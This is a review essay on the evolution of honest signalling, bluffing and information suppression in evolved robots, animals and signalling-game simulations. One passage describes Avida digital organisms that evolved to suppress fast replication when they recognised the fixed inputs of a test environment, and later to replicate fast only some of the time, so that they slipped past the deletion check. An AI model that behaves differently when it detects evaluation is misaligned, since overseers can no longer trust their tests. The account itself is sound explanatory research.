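Yong (2009) explained the mechanism correctly, including the crowding, the competition and the weakening selection, but the headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, still presented it as deception. IEEE Spectrum's headline, reproduced in EPFL's *Online article on IEEE Spectrum Online*, was "Robots evolve to exploit inadvertent cues", which describes the receivers accurately but leaves out the suppression of information.

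The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1978 that deceivers should spread quickly wherever they do better than honest signallers, and that deception should therefore be common in nature. Mitri contrasts this argument with the robot result. The robots had a strong conflict of interest, but they mainly evolved concealment. A sender that has been giving away information by accident can gain a good deal just by stopping, without making receivers believe anything false. Using "lying" for both concealment and false signals makes it impossible to ask when a conflict of interest leads to each.

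### Hiding only from an observer

The robots could detect other robots only by their lamps, so they could not adjust their concealment to their audience, as some animals can. Loukola, Laaksonen and colleagues (2014), in *Active hiding of social information from information-parasites*, studied great tits, which often cover their eggs with hair before they begin to incubate them. Pied flycatchers visit the tits' nests and are more likely to copy a tit's choice of nest site if the nest holds many eggs. The flycatchers benefit from nesting nearby, while the tits suffer from the competition and raise fewer young.

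Loukola and colleagues removed the hair from tits' nests in two parts of Finland and put out a supply of sheep's wool. They then placed a stuffed bird five metres from each nest and played its song for five minutes. Each nest got a flycatcher on one day and a waxwing, which doesn't compete with tits, on the other, in random order. A day after seeing the flycatcher, the tits had added about 41% more hair to the nest than a day after seeing the waxwing, and had covered their eggs more fully. Covering the eggs probably has other uses, such as keeping them warm, but warmth alone would not explain why the tits responded differently to the two species. Flycatchers may also be able to counter the concealment, since observers have seen some of them pull hair off the eggs.

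Digital organisms have evolved something similar in response to a test. Discover (2005) describes Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, and can copy themselves faster if they perform certain calculations. According to Lehman and colleagues, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster replication so he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

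The organisms withheld information in the sense that they suppressed a behaviour exactly where it would have counted against them. This goes further than the robots' dark lamps, which left competitors without a clue, because a speed test always yields a result, and an organism that doesn't replicate gets a result of zero. The system then responded to the fast organism as it should have responded to a slow one, and the fast organism survived because of it. This fits Searcy and Nowicki's functional definition of deception quite well, although the receiver was a fixed procedure that Ofria had written and could not evolve a better response.

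The organisms need not have represented the test as a test. They needed only to stop replicating in response to certain inputs, and deleting the faster mutants that lacked this response was enough to spread it. When Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, the organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the calculations that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test and could still replicate quickly later. This is withholding only in a loose sense, because the organism behaved the same way everywhere and passed if it happened to be slow during the test. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors,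 which no longer required a separate test.

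## When shared interests keep evolved signals honest

In the 2007 experiment, cloned robots evolved to signal honestly about food with their lamps, while unrelated robots tended to turn the same kind of lamps off near food. Kinship is only one way to align the interests of senders and receivers, and a simple game is enough to work out how closely those interests must align for signals to be honest.

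### Noble's signalling game

In *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, Noble (1999) modelled a signaller that knows whether the state is high (for example, there is food nearby) or low (there is none), and a receiver that knows only whether the signaller sent a signal. The two states are equally likely. Sending a signal lowers the signaller's payoff by Cₛ. The receiver can do nothing or respond, for instance by approaching, which lowers its own payoff by Cᵣ. A response in the high state adds Pₛ to the signaller's payoff and Pᵣ to the receiver's. Pₛ can be negative, for example if the receiver eats food the signaller would otherwise have had to itself.

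The payoffs, with the signaller's first, are:

| | High state | Low state |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, no response | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| No signal, response | Pₛ, Pᵣ − Cᵣ | 0, −Cᵣ |
| Signal, no response | −Cₛ, 0 | −Cₛ, 0 |
| Signal, response | Pₛ − Cₛ, Pᵣ − Cᵣ | −Cₛ, −Cᵣ |

Suppose that everyone signals only in the high state and responds only to signals. A rare individual could depart from this in four ways:

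- **Staying silent in the high state** saves Cₛ but forfeits Pₛ, so it does worse if Pₛ > Cₛ.
- **Signalling in the low state** costs Cₛ and earns nothing, so it does worse if Cₛ > 0.
- **Ignoring a signal** saves Cᵣ but forfeits Pᵣ, so it does worse if Pᵣ > Cᵣ.
- **Responding to silence** costs Cᵣ and earns nothing, so it does worse if Cᵣ > 0.

Honest signalling is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy when

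Pₛ > Cₛ > 0 and Pᵣ > Cᵣ > 0

The signaller and the responder both have to gain more than they lose. Signalling and responding also have to involve some loss, because otherwise individuals that did either at the wrong time would be no worse off and could spread by chance.

Noble then ran evolutionary simulations to check whether communication could appear where the analysis found no stable strategy. Each population had 100 individuals with four-bit genomes, one bit for each choice in the list above, and played 500 games per generation for 500 generations. Noble fixed both costs at 1, varied Pₛ and Pᵣ over every whole number from −5 to 5, and ran each of the 121 pairs 25 times. One set of runs began with honest populations and another with populations that did not signal.

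Noble found no communication in the final generation when one side gained from it and the other lost, even in populations that had started out honest. Communication also failed to evolve in some cases where both sides would have gained. If Pᵣ is more than twice Cᵣ, a receiver gains overall by approaching every time, since half its trips lead to food. The signaller then benefits without having to signal. Populations that began without signals stayed in this state, whereas honest populations with the same payoffs stayed honest.

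Honest signalling is easier in this game because what receivers do in the low state doesn't affect signallers. When Noble changed the game so that signallers always benefited from a response, like the low-quality males in the mating game, communication broke down almost completely. It recovered when the penalty for signalling in the low state was five times as large.

Two other changes let signallers exploit receivers. Noble made both in a version of the game where signals varied in strength and receivers responded to any signal above a threshold. In one, receivers got a bonus for a low threshold, as if the same sense also helped them find food. In the other, thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate, so receivers adapted more slowly. In both cases, signals evolved even where responding to them harmed receivers. The bonus resembles the crowding at the food, which gave the unrelated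 robots a reason to keep approaching blue light.

### Kinship and reliability

A signaller may lose by signalling and still favour its own genes if the receiver is likely to carry them too. Kin selection theory takes this into account by adding the receiver's gain to the signaller's payoff, multiplied by their relatedness r. In Noble's notation, signalling in the high state then pays when

Pₛ − Cₛ + r(Pᵣ − Cᵣ) > 0

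For example, if the signal itself barely affects the signaller's fitness, but sharing food lowers that fitness by 1 and raises the receiver's by a net 3, selection favours signalling once their relatedness, r, exceeds one third.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested five levels of relatedness: 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1. The task was the same as before, but groups had eight robots and only six could fit at the food. In every treatment, the best 20% of robots became parents regardless of group, so the treatments differed only in relatedness.

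The researchers produced the intermediate levels by mixing clones in different proportions. If seven robots in a group share one genome and the eighth has another, for instance, 42 of the 56 possible sender-receiver pairs are clones, so r is 0.75. The researchers evolved 30 populations at each level for 500 generations and measured reliability with the entropy index from the suppression experiment, excluding moments when a robot saw no blue light.

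Reliability rose with relatedness (correlation 0.58), as did foraging performance (correlation 0.64). More closely related robots lit up more often near the food and less often near the poison or in the rest of the arena. Performance did not differ significantly between groups of clones (relatedness 1) and groups of seven clones and one outsider (relatedness 0.75). However, a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to only about a third of the variation in reliability, so other causes may explain much of the rest.

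Relatives might also have foraged better for reasons unrelated to signalling, such as pushing each other less at the food. To check this, Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that could light their lamps but could not see blue light. The correlation between relatedness and performance fell to 0.12 and was no longer significant, which is good evidence that the benefit came from the light signals.

In the same control, robots at relatedness 0 that could see the light fed significantly worse than blind ones. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to information suppression, which did not evolve among the blind robots. Suppression explains why the light was less reliable, but not why the robots fed worse, because the blind robots could not use the light's information either. Seeing the light must have done the unrelated robots some harm. They may have followed misleading lights, or some may have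 inherited responses to light that made them forage badly, as Mitri's thesis found for a small minority.

### Why counting signals is misleading

Biologists can rarely measure what a receiver perceives, so they often use how frequently animals signal as a measure of honesty. In the robots, the total frequency of signalling had no significant correlation with relatedness. Populations that signalled more performed worse when the robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) and better when they were clones (0.88), with no significant relation at the three levels of relatedness in between. Reliability, however, was associated with better performance at every level of relatedness above 0.

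Where a robot lights its lamp matters more than how often, since a lamp that is always on gives little information about the robot's location. Mitri and colleagues point out that animal studies interpret signal frequency in opposite ways. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, and ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives. Researchers take both as signs of reliable signalling, because exaggerated begging takes food from nestmates, whereas an alarm call mainly helps others.

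Signalling frequency was a somewhat better guide to foraging success in a further experiment, in which a robot lost 0.04 points for each time step its lamp was on. More signalling went with better foraging at the three highest levels of relatedness, but still with worse foraging at the two lowest.

### Neighbours as relatives

Mitri and colleagues deliberately put clones into groups. Relatives can also end up signalling to each other without being grouped this way, if offspring stay close to their parents and signals don't carry far.

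In *Altruism in the evolution of communication*, Ackley and Littman (1994) used this idea in a large simulation where speakers gained nothing tangible from telling the truth. Tal's (1998) seminar notes on the paper describe individuals living in groups of eight on a grid of 128 by 128 groups. Everyone in a group faced the same arrangement of food and predators, but each individual was short-sighted and could benefit from what others had noticed. Without communication, no individual could score more than −12 in a day. Individuals talked only within their own group and mostly bred there too, so their listeners were usually kin.

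Whether communication lasted depended on how individuals moved between groups. When migrants were chosen at random, a condition called "wind", communicators appeared that scored 26 in a group of their own clones. Another type, which scored only −12 among its own clones, misled the communicators and almost wiped them out. Ackley and Littman call individuals that exploit altruistic communication "information parasites".

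Communication did better when migration favoured the offspring of high-scoring parents, who met at "festivals". With festivals and no wind, communicators appeared after about 5,000 days, and the best scored 142. A single disruptive individual could no longer enter a successful group and destroy it. But each simulation took weeks, and Tal notes that Ackley and Littman ran each version only once or twice, so the comparison between wind and festivals is based on very few runs.

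*Location, Location, Location* (Grim, Wardach and Beltrani, 2006) isolated the effect of local breeding in a simpler model. Cells sit in fixed places on a 64-by-64 grid, while 50 food sources and 100 predators wander across it. A cell gains a point if food lands on it while its mouth is open, and loses one if a predator lands on it while it is not hiding. Its strategy determines which of two sounds it makes, if any, when it feeds or gets hurt, and how it reacts to each sound from a neighbour. Of the 81 possible strategies, two are "perfect communicators", which use one sound for food and the other for predators and react correctly to both.

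Grim and colleagues began with six strategies, none of which communicated perfectly. In one version, they bred the two most successful strategies on the whole grid and scattered the offspring at random. Communication did not take hold in 10,000 generations. In the other, each cell bred with a more successful neighbour if it had one, and everything else stayed the same. By generation 1,039, one perfectly communicating strategy filled the grid.

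A cell gains nothing directly by making a sound after it feeds, but its neighbours benefit because they open their mouths in response and the food may wander onto them next. With local breeding, those neighbours probably have the same strategy and will call in turn. A cell that listens but never calls can benefit from callers around it, but once its offspring surround it, they hear few calls.

Grim and colleagues stress that their communicators flourished without the free riders that were a problem in Ackley and Littman's model. But their callers had little to lose, because calling carries no penalty and neighbours that eat don't use up the food. Noble also tried a spatial version, with 100 individuals that played and bred only with their neighbours. Signals became more reliable where both sides already gained from them, but signallers with nothing to gain still did not signal. Signalling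 carried a penalty in Noble's model, which may explain the difference from Grim and colleagues' result.

Another drawback of living among relatives is that neighbours are also competitors, as Noble, Di Paolo and Bullock discuss in *Adaptive Factors in the Evolution of Signalling Systems*. If individuals compete over the same distance at which they help each other, the harm of strengthening a competitor can cancel the benefit of helping a relative. Tal makes a similar point about Ackley and Littman's model, which depended on breeding and communication overlapping only partly. If they had overlapped completely, individuals would have had little reason to help the group-mates they competed with.

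Local copying can create a kind of kinship in real robot swarms too. Cazenille and colleagues describe robots that keep learning after deployment by sending their neural network weights to nearby robots. Neighbours come to share parameters much as relatives share genes, and earlier work found that such robots can reduce their own chances of survival to help those they share information with.

Designers often cannot reward each robot for exactly what it contributes. An exact calculation would have to consider every subset of the swarm, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional robot. A swarm of clones avoids the problem, but the usual way of optimising one needs a central coordinator, which a swarm that learns in the field doesn't have. Cazenille and colleagues suggest that high relatedness can partly compensate for rewards that don't quite match the swarm's interest.

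### How the order of innovations shaped signals

Kinship does not determine which signals evolve, even in groups of clones. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) evolved 20 populations of simulated robots under identical conditions for 1,000 generations. The robots foraged in groups of 20 clones and could detect food only when they were on top of it. Each could emit blue or green light, and neither colour had a meaning at the start.

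Robots in all 20 populations came to light up in one colour while on the food. In 11 populations, that was the only signal. In the other nine, robots also used the second colour away from the food, signalling that there was none there. The populations with one signal performed better, spending an average of 19.6% of their time on the food, compared with 16.8% for those with two.

The two kinds of population had begun to diverge within ten generations. Robots came to rely on the second colour in populations where it spread before the food signal, but it soon fell out of use where the food signal spread first. To confirm this, Wischmann and colleagues went back to each generation and blocked one colour at a time. Blocking the second colour away from the food reduced performance in the two-signal populations from the second generation on, but never had a significant effect in the others.

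The less efficient system persisted because changing only the signal or only the response would have disrupted it. The poison signals in the 2007 experiment persisted for much the same reason. A shared interest kept the signals honest in both kinds of population, but it did not lead every population to the more efficient system.

The ranking reversed when two populations shared a food source. Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from one population into an arena with ten from another, with room for at most 14 at the food. Performance fell by 43.6%, to 0.111, in the one-signal populations, but by only 16.1%, to 0.140, in the two-signal ones. No population had evolved alongside rivals, so selection had not favoured this robustness.

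Mismatched codes may be part of the explanation. The colours were arbitrary, so one population's signal for "no food here" could be another's signal for food. One-signal robots might then have followed their rivals' lights away from the food. Such lights would mislead the robots that followed them and benefit the senders, but they would not be deceptive in the functional sense, because they evolved to inform clones rather than to mislead rivals.

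### Whether common interest is necessary

In Noble's basic game, communication lasted only where both sides gained from it. But Noble notes that the two sides' preferences differ before either knows the state. The signaller would prefer a receiver that always responds, because that saves the cost of signalling, while the receiver would prefer an honest signaller, because that saves pointless trips. If this difference counts as a conflict, all the communication in Noble's simulations evolved despite one.

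Honest signalling also appears in other models, even when sender and receiver want different responses in the same state. Noble and colleagues describe a game by Di Paolo in which one player finds food and can either attract a second player or distract it. The players share the food equally if the second one comes; otherwise the first gets a share *c* greater than one half. In a large, well-mixed population, no strategy is stable. When Di Paolo simulated individuals in space, with local breeding and food that ran low where many fed, they shared far more often than chance if *c* was only slightly above one half. Sharing declined steadily as *c* rose and reached the chance level at about 0.65.

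Space helped because the players formed clusters, and most lasting family lines began near a cluster's centre. Selfish players could invade the centre, but after even a small increase in their numbers they could no longer survive there. They died out, and sharers could fill the gap again. This could count as kin selection, but a simple estimate of genetic relatedness was inconclusive.

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, examined the question over a much wider range of games. Their games had three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, and the messages were cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing, bound nobody and could not be verified. To measure common interest, the researchers took each state in turn and counted how many of the three pairs of acts the sender and receiver ranked in opposite order. With D disagreements out of a possible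 nine, common interest is

C = 1 − D/9

Martínez and Godfrey-Smith generated 1,500 random games for each of the ten values of C and ran each game from 1,000 random starting populations, for a total of 15 million simulations. The proportion in which communication evolved rose steadily with C. Communication still evolved in a few cases when C was 0, where the two sides rank the acts in exactly opposite order in every state, and in some of these rare cases the messages carried substantial information. They did not check whether each population had settled down, so some may still have been changing. Their earlier search for equilibria, reported in *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013), also found informative signalling with zero common interest, though again rarely.

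It is not obvious how communication could be stable when the sender and receiver have opposite preferences. Suppose the receiver answers each message with one fixed act. In every state, the sender then chooses the message that produces the available act it likes most, which is the one the receiver likes least. The receiver would do better to change its responses, so the system collapses.

But a receiver can also choose between acts at random, with different probabilities for different messages. A ranking of three acts doesn't determine whether someone prefers the middle one for certain or a gamble between the best and the worst. Both sides may therefore benefit from the same gamble even if they rank every pair of acts in opposite order. This couldn't happen with Noble's receivers, which had only two possible responses, because anyone who prefers one of two responses also prefers the gamble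 that makes it more likely.

Communication can also persist without ever becoming stable. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated players who first send a free cooperative signal or stay silent, then decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to give their partner a larger benefit. Each player does best by receiving the benefit without giving one. Players usually imitate successful neighbours but occasionally explore by switching to a random strategy. On networks where players had about four neighbours each, cooperation was highest when they explored in about one update in a thousand. In well-mixed populations, cooperation failed without exploration and rose only very slightly with it.

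At moderate rates of exploration, the strategies replaced one another in a cycle:

1. In a population of silent defectors, players who signal and cooperate only with other signallers form clusters and spread.
2. Unconditional cooperators replace them, because the model charges a small reasoning cost for conditional strategies.
3. Players who stay silent, defect against signallers and cooperate with other silent players exploit the unconditional cooperators.
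4. Silent defectors exploit these players in turn, and the cycle starts again.

Song and colleagues class the silent exploiters in the third step as deceptive because their signal doesn't match their actions. But these exploiters make no false promise, and they benefit from cooperation that others promise openly. A strategy of signalling cooperation and then defecting was also available, but it was not part of the cycle. When the conflict of interest was severe, because cooperators had to give up too much relative to the benefit of cooperating, lasting clusters of cooperators did not form at any rate of exploration.

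## How signal cost and retaliation limit bluffing

Robots that share a genome gain when their companions feed, which helps keep their signals honest. Two animals that want the same burrow have no such common interest. Each does best if the other leaves, so a weak animal has a reason to threaten as if it were strong. Yet animals often settle contests by display instead of fighting. Noble's *Tough guys don't dance* describes mantis shrimps that compete for cavities in coral reefs and often deter rivals just by spreading their claws. A recently moulted shrimp is soft and would lose a fight, but it can still drive off a stronger intruder with the same display.

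Some displays can't be faked. Only a large toad can croak at a low pitch, for example, as de Bourcier and Wheeler (1995) point out in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*. But threats that any animal can make should lose their effect as bluffing spreads, as free signals do in the mating game. Two kinds of penalty could prevent this. The threat may be costly to produce, or it may provoke an opponent that the bluffer can't beat.

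### The handicap principle

The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that a signal can be reliable because it is wasteful, an idea known as the handicap principle. An animal that wastes energy on a display shows that it had energy to spare. Under this principle, the signal must cost more than conveying the message requires, and the cost must weigh more heavily on weak animals than on strong ones.

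Suppose that driving off an opponent is worth 10, and that a display costs a strong animal 4 and a weak one 12. A strong animal gains 6 by displaying, while a weak one loses 2 even if the display works every time. Opponents can therefore believe that an animal that displays is strong. If the display cost every animal 4, weak animals would also gain 6, so they would all display too.

In 1990, Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which costly, honest signalling is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Existing models did not cover groups of animals that all signal and respond to one another at once, so de Bourcier and Wheeler simulated such a group.

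### Artificial animals that pay to threaten

The simulated animals lived on a square plane, where they needed food to survive and did better if others stayed out of their foraging area. At each time step, greater hunger made an animal more likely to move towards food, greater aggression made it more likely to move towards another animal, and greater perceived threat made it more likely to move away from one. If two animals touched, they fought, and each lost 100 units of energy per time step. An animal's aggression rose by a tenth when it moved towards another animal and fell by a hundredth when it made any other move.

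Whenever another animal was in view, an animal sent a signal of strength

S = A + (C/100)A

where A is its current aggression and C is an inherited number from 0 to 100. An animal with a C of 0 signalled its true aggression, and one with a C of 100 signalled twice as much. De Bourcier and Wheeler used no fitness function. An animal that reached 1,000 units of energy had one offspring, which inherited its C with occasional mutations, and an animal that ran out of energy died.

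Signalling used the same amount of energy per unit of aggression for every animal. This took a larger share of a small reserve, which is how the model included the handicap principle's second condition. At the starting aggression level of 100, an extreme bluffer signalled 200. At 0.002 units of energy per unit of aggression, signalling the additional 100 used 0.2 units of energy per time step, compared with 3 for staying alive and moving. At 0.2 per unit, it used 20, nearly half the energy in a particle of food.

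At the low signal cost, animals that exaggerated by 75 to 100% were by far the most successful group in every run. Mutation kept producing animals that exaggerated less, but they never became established again. At the high cost, the groups that exaggerated by less than 50% always dominated, though some bluffing was still advantageous. When de Bourcier and Wheeler raised the cost much further to enforce greater honesty, the whole population died out.

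The set-up guaranteed some reliability because an animal could inflate its signal by a fixed proportion but couldn't signal more strongly when calm than when aroused. Bullock (1997), in *Evolutionary Simulation Models*, objects that this kind of rule restricts the possible strategies too much. If every animal doubled its signal, receivers could work out the true value by halving it, but the receivers in this set-up treated each signal as accurate.

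De Bourcier and Wheeler then let the receivers evolve too. Each animal inherited a second number, K, from 0 to 200, and perceived an incoming signal R as a threat of T = R·K/100. They also changed the signal to S = A·C/100, with C from 0 to 200, so that animals could understate their aggression.

At the low signal cost, animals with a C above 150, which exaggerated their aggression, dominated most of the time. The most successful receivers usually had a K above 150, so they magnified these threats further and perceived between 2.25 and 4 times the signaller's real aggression. De Bourcier and Wheeler think this was because the animals had no other information about their opponents. An animal that ignored threats followed only its own aggression, which led it into damaging fights.

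At the high cost, the dominant signallers had a C below 50, while the dominant receivers still had a K above 150. If C is 50 and K is 200, the receiver perceives the signaller's real aggression, and the signal costs half as much as a literal one. De Bourcier and Wheeler conclude that the population moved towards the equivalent of reliable signalling. But 50 and 200 are the upper limits of those ranges, and every other combination within them makes the signaller seem less aggressive than it is. De Bourcier and Wheeler also show only a single run for each cost and describe their analysis as unfinished.

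### Free threats and retaliation

In 1985, the biologist Magnus Enquist showed that threats can be honest even if they cost nothing to produce. In Enquist's game, two animals compete for something worth V that they cannot divide. Each is strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Each first chooses between two free signals, one that serves as a threat and one that serves as a sign of submission. Each animal then sees the other's signal and attacks, flees, or waits and attacks only if its opponent stays.

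Honest animals threaten if they are strong and submit if they are weak. Two animals of the same strength fight. When a strong animal meets a weak one, the weak one flees and the strong one lets it go. A bluffer is a weak animal that threatens. Other weak animals flee and leave it the prize, but a strong opponent responds to the threat by attacking immediately, and the bluffer can't escape unharmed.

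Let *c* be what a fight costs a weak animal against another weak one, and *d* what an attack by a strong one costs it. If everyone else is honest and the small costs of fleeing, waiting and chasing are ignored, a weak animal's payoffs are:

| | Strong opponent | Weak opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | V/2 − c |
| Bluffing | −d | V |

The V/2 is there because two weak animals are equally likely to win. If half the population is weak, each column counts for half, and honesty does better when

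V/2 − c > V − d

or, rearranged,

d > V/2 + c

With *V* = 100 and *c* = 15, the threshold for *d* is 65. If *d* is 70, an honest weak animal averages 17.5 per contest and a bluffer averages 15, so bluffing fails. If *d* is 50, the bluffer averages 25, which is more than the honest animal gets, so bluffing spreads.

The threshold also depends on how often a bluffer meets a strong opponent. If a share *q* of the population is weak, honesty requires

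d > (V/2 + c) · q/(1 − q)

The threshold doubles to 130 when two thirds of the animals are weak. Retaliation therefore deters bluffing best where strong animals are common, and it does not deter animals that can threaten and then escape unharmed.

If the threat is also costly to produce, the result can be the opposite of what the handicap principle predicts. *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (Hurd, 1997) adds such a cost to Enquist's game. A strong animal would beat a weak one anyway, so its threat only saves it an easy fight. If that fight costs it 10 and half its opponents are weak, the threat saves it 5 on average and isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. A weak animal gains more from signalling, because its signal protects it from a strong opponent's attack. With *d* = 100, *c* = 15 and V = 100, it does better to signal its weakness honestly as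 long as the signal costs less than 17.5. A signal that costs 10 can therefore be stable as a sign of weakness but not as a sign of strength. Hurd expects this only where opponents signal simultaneously and value the prize equally, and notes that animals would abandon the costly signal if they had another free one.

### Bluffs that opponents ignore

Enquist's game has one exchange of signals followed by one decision, whereas real contests unfold gradually. Noble simulated contests of up to 50 time steps in which the animals had no separate signals. Each animal moved along a scale from fleeing to attacking, in view of its opponent. Reaching either end took at least four steps, so an animal could threaten by advancing and then back down. The prize was worth 100. Fighting ability ranged from 5 to 15, and an attacker drained that much energy from its opponent per time step. Small neural networks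 controlled the animals and evolved for 5,000 generations.

Strong animals nearly always began by advancing. In a typical run, the weakest did so about a third of the time, which Noble regards as attempted bluffing. To find out whether opponents responded, Noble also evolved animals that couldn't see each other's movements. All-out fights decided 24.5% of contests when the animals could see each other, which was not significantly different from the proportion when they couldn't. Fights became rare only when Noble let animals perceive their opponent's actual strength. There was no sign that the weak animals' advances led opponents to respond wrongly, so they were not deceptive in the functional sense.

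Noble concludes that the results do not support Enquist's prediction, but retaliation in these contests may have been too mild to meet Enquist's condition. That condition requires a bluffer to lose more than 50 units of energy plus the energy lost in an equal fight. A bluffer that advanced for one step and then retreated as fast as possible would be attacked for about two steps and lose about 30 units against the strongest opponent.

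### Whether honest animals and bluffers can coexist

Even if bluffing is advantageous in an honest population, some weak animals may remain honest. Bluffers benefit from honest weak animals, which become rarer as bluffing spreads. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. In 2000, Szabolcs Számadó used it to show that honesty and bluffing can coexist in Enquist's game. Either a fixed share of weak animals always bluff, or each weak animal bluffs with a fixed probability, much as trained game players can learn to do.

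The numbers from before show how this works. Let *p* be the share of weak animals that bluff, with V = 100, *c* = 15 and *d* = 50, and add up what a weak animal gets from one strong and one weak opponent. An honest animal gets 35(1 − *p*), because it wins nothing from bluffers. A bluffer loses 50 to the strong opponent and wins 100 from an honest weak one. If it meets another bluffer, both threaten and both flee. Számadó's payoffs give each of them V/2 − *c*, or 35, in that case, so the bluffer's total is

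−50 + 100(1 − p) + 35p = 50 − 65p

The two totals are equal when *p* is one half. Bluffing does better below that share and worse above it, so the mixture is stable as long as no other strategies are available.

The original model subtracts the cost of a fight even when both animals run away, which is odd. In their 2013 criticism of the model, Helgesen and colleagues instead gave each of these animals the full V/2, or 50. The bluffer's total is then 50(1 − *p*), which is higher than the honest animal's 35(1 − *p*) until every weak animal bluffs. With these values of V and *c*, the original payoffs allow a mixture of bluffing and honesty when *d* is between 35 and 65, while the revised payoffs allow one only when *d* is between 50 and 65.

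Helgesen and colleagues also objected that the model left out most of the possible strategies. The omission matters because a bluffer that can't escape a strong opponent loses nothing by fighting back. A bluffer that fights whenever its opponent also threatens would take the prize from bluffers that flee.

Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, describes conflicting results from earlier simulations. Szalai and Számadó (2009) simulated populations with eight strategies and more than 10,000 combinations of payoffs, and found several stable mixtures of honest and dishonest animals. Hamblin and Hurd (2007), in *Genetic Algorithms and non ESS solutions to game theory models*, started from random or nearly random populations, and no signalling evolved. Helgesen and colleagues agreed with Hamblin and Hurd, and reported that no mixed cheating evolved either.

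Számadó tried to find out which assumptions made the difference. In the new simulations, animals could evolve any of the 36 strategies the game allows. Számadó ran the simulations with both sets of payoffs, starting some populations from random strategies and others from the eight used in 2009.

Letting the full set of strategies evolve had the smallest effect. The revised payoffs made mixed cheating rarer but never eliminated it across the 2009 parameter range, as expected from the calculation above. The starting population mattered much more. Populations that began with the eight strategies often reached honest or mixed signalling, depending on the parameters, whereas random populations mostly ended without any signalling, which reduced honest outcomes at least as much as mixed ones.

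Számadó defends the narrower start by arguing that signals probably evolve from cues that already carry information, such as the opening moves of a fight. The unrelated robots' attraction to blue light also began with a cue. But the eight strategies already included honest signallers and animals that responded appropriately to them, so these runs show only how signalling develops once it exists. Számadó also took the 3,000 parameter combinations from regions where signalling had evolved in the 2009 study, so the results don't show how common signalling would be across all possible payoffs.

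When Számadó ran simulations with the parameter values that Helgesen and colleagues had used, populations nearly always ended without signalling, whatever the payoffs and starting strategies. Part of the reason may be that Számadó kept strength heritable and able to evolve, whereas Helgesen and colleagues had fixed the proportion of strong animals. In four of the 12 parameter combinations, a fight harmed a strong animal no more than a fight with an equal harmed a weak one, and the strong animal won more often. Selection would then tend to eliminate weak animals, and without differences in strength there is nothing to signal. For those combinations, Számadó's runs are a poor test of what happens when both kinds of animal are always present.

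Számadó suggests that birdsong may provide a real example of such a mixture. Several species sing quietly before they attack. In song sparrows, this soft song reliably predicts an attack, takes almost no effort to produce and provokes retaliation. Some less aggressive sparrows use threats more than their behaviour warrants, and some aggressive ones use them less. Frequency-dependent selection could maintain these differences, although the researchers who found them proposed other explanations. Most threat displays are less informative than soft song. Hurd writes in an encyclopaedia article on honest signals that they predict attacks only weakly.

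### Honest signals that evolution rarely reaches

The starting population also matters outside Enquist's game. Bullock simulated a game with the same conflict as the mating game, in which every signaller wants a reward that the observer should give only to high-quality signallers. Honest signalling is stable if the signal costs high-quality signallers less than the reward is worth to them, and costs low-quality signallers more than it is worth to them.

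The handicap principle requires the signal to cost high-quality signallers less, but neither condition does. Suppose the reward is worth 50 to a high-quality signaller and 30 to a low-quality one, and the signal costs them 45 and 35 respectively. The high-quality signaller gains 5 by signalling and the low-quality one loses 5, even though the signal costs the high-quality signaller more.

If the burden of signalling was low enough for both high- and low-quality signallers to benefit, but high-quality signallers benefited more, Bullock's populations could settle into a fluctuating mixture of honesty and bluffing. Most observers still believed the signal. Whenever bluffing became more common, observers benefited less from believing, so bluffers had fewer believers to exploit. The populations started from random strategies, so in this game, at least, mixed cheating can evolve without a favourable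 start.

Bullock also built a version in which quality, signals and responses all varied continuously. The signaller's fitness was

w = p·q^R − a·q^S

where *q* is its quality, *a* the strength of its signal and *p* the strength of the observer's response. R determines how the value of a response changes with quality, and S how the cost of a signal does. A slightly stronger signal costs q^S, and a slightly stronger response is worth q^R, so the cost relative to the benefit is q^(S − R). Better signallers can afford stronger signals if this ratio falls as quality rises, which happens when R is greater than S. The handicap principle covers cases where the cost itself falls with quality, so that S is negative. But if R is 1 and S is 0.5, honesty is stable even though signals cost better signallers more.

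Honest signals did not have to be extravagant. When R was only slightly greater than S, the best signallers signalled only a little more strongly than the worst. But whether a population ended up honest depended on how it started. Bullock ran 441 combinations of R and S from three kinds of starting population, with ten runs of 1,000 generations each. Wherever R was greater than S, populations that began honest stayed honest. Those that began with random strategies often ended without signalling, and those that began with no signals or responses rarely became honest. *A continuous evolutionary simulation model of the attainability of honest signalling equilibria* (1998), a paper on the same model, describes the basins of attraction as relatively small, meaning that evolution reaches honest signalling from only a limited range of starting populations.

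The Sir Philip Sidney game, a well-known model of dishonesty, raises the same problem. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the game, which is named after an English soldier and poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded man. As Hamblin (2007) describes it in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*, one player, the donor, has water that the other, the beneficiary, would like. Either or both may be thirsty, and the beneficiary can signal thirst before the donor decides whether to give the water away. The donor would like to know whether the beneficiary needs the water, but a beneficiary that is not thirsty may still want to signal thirst.

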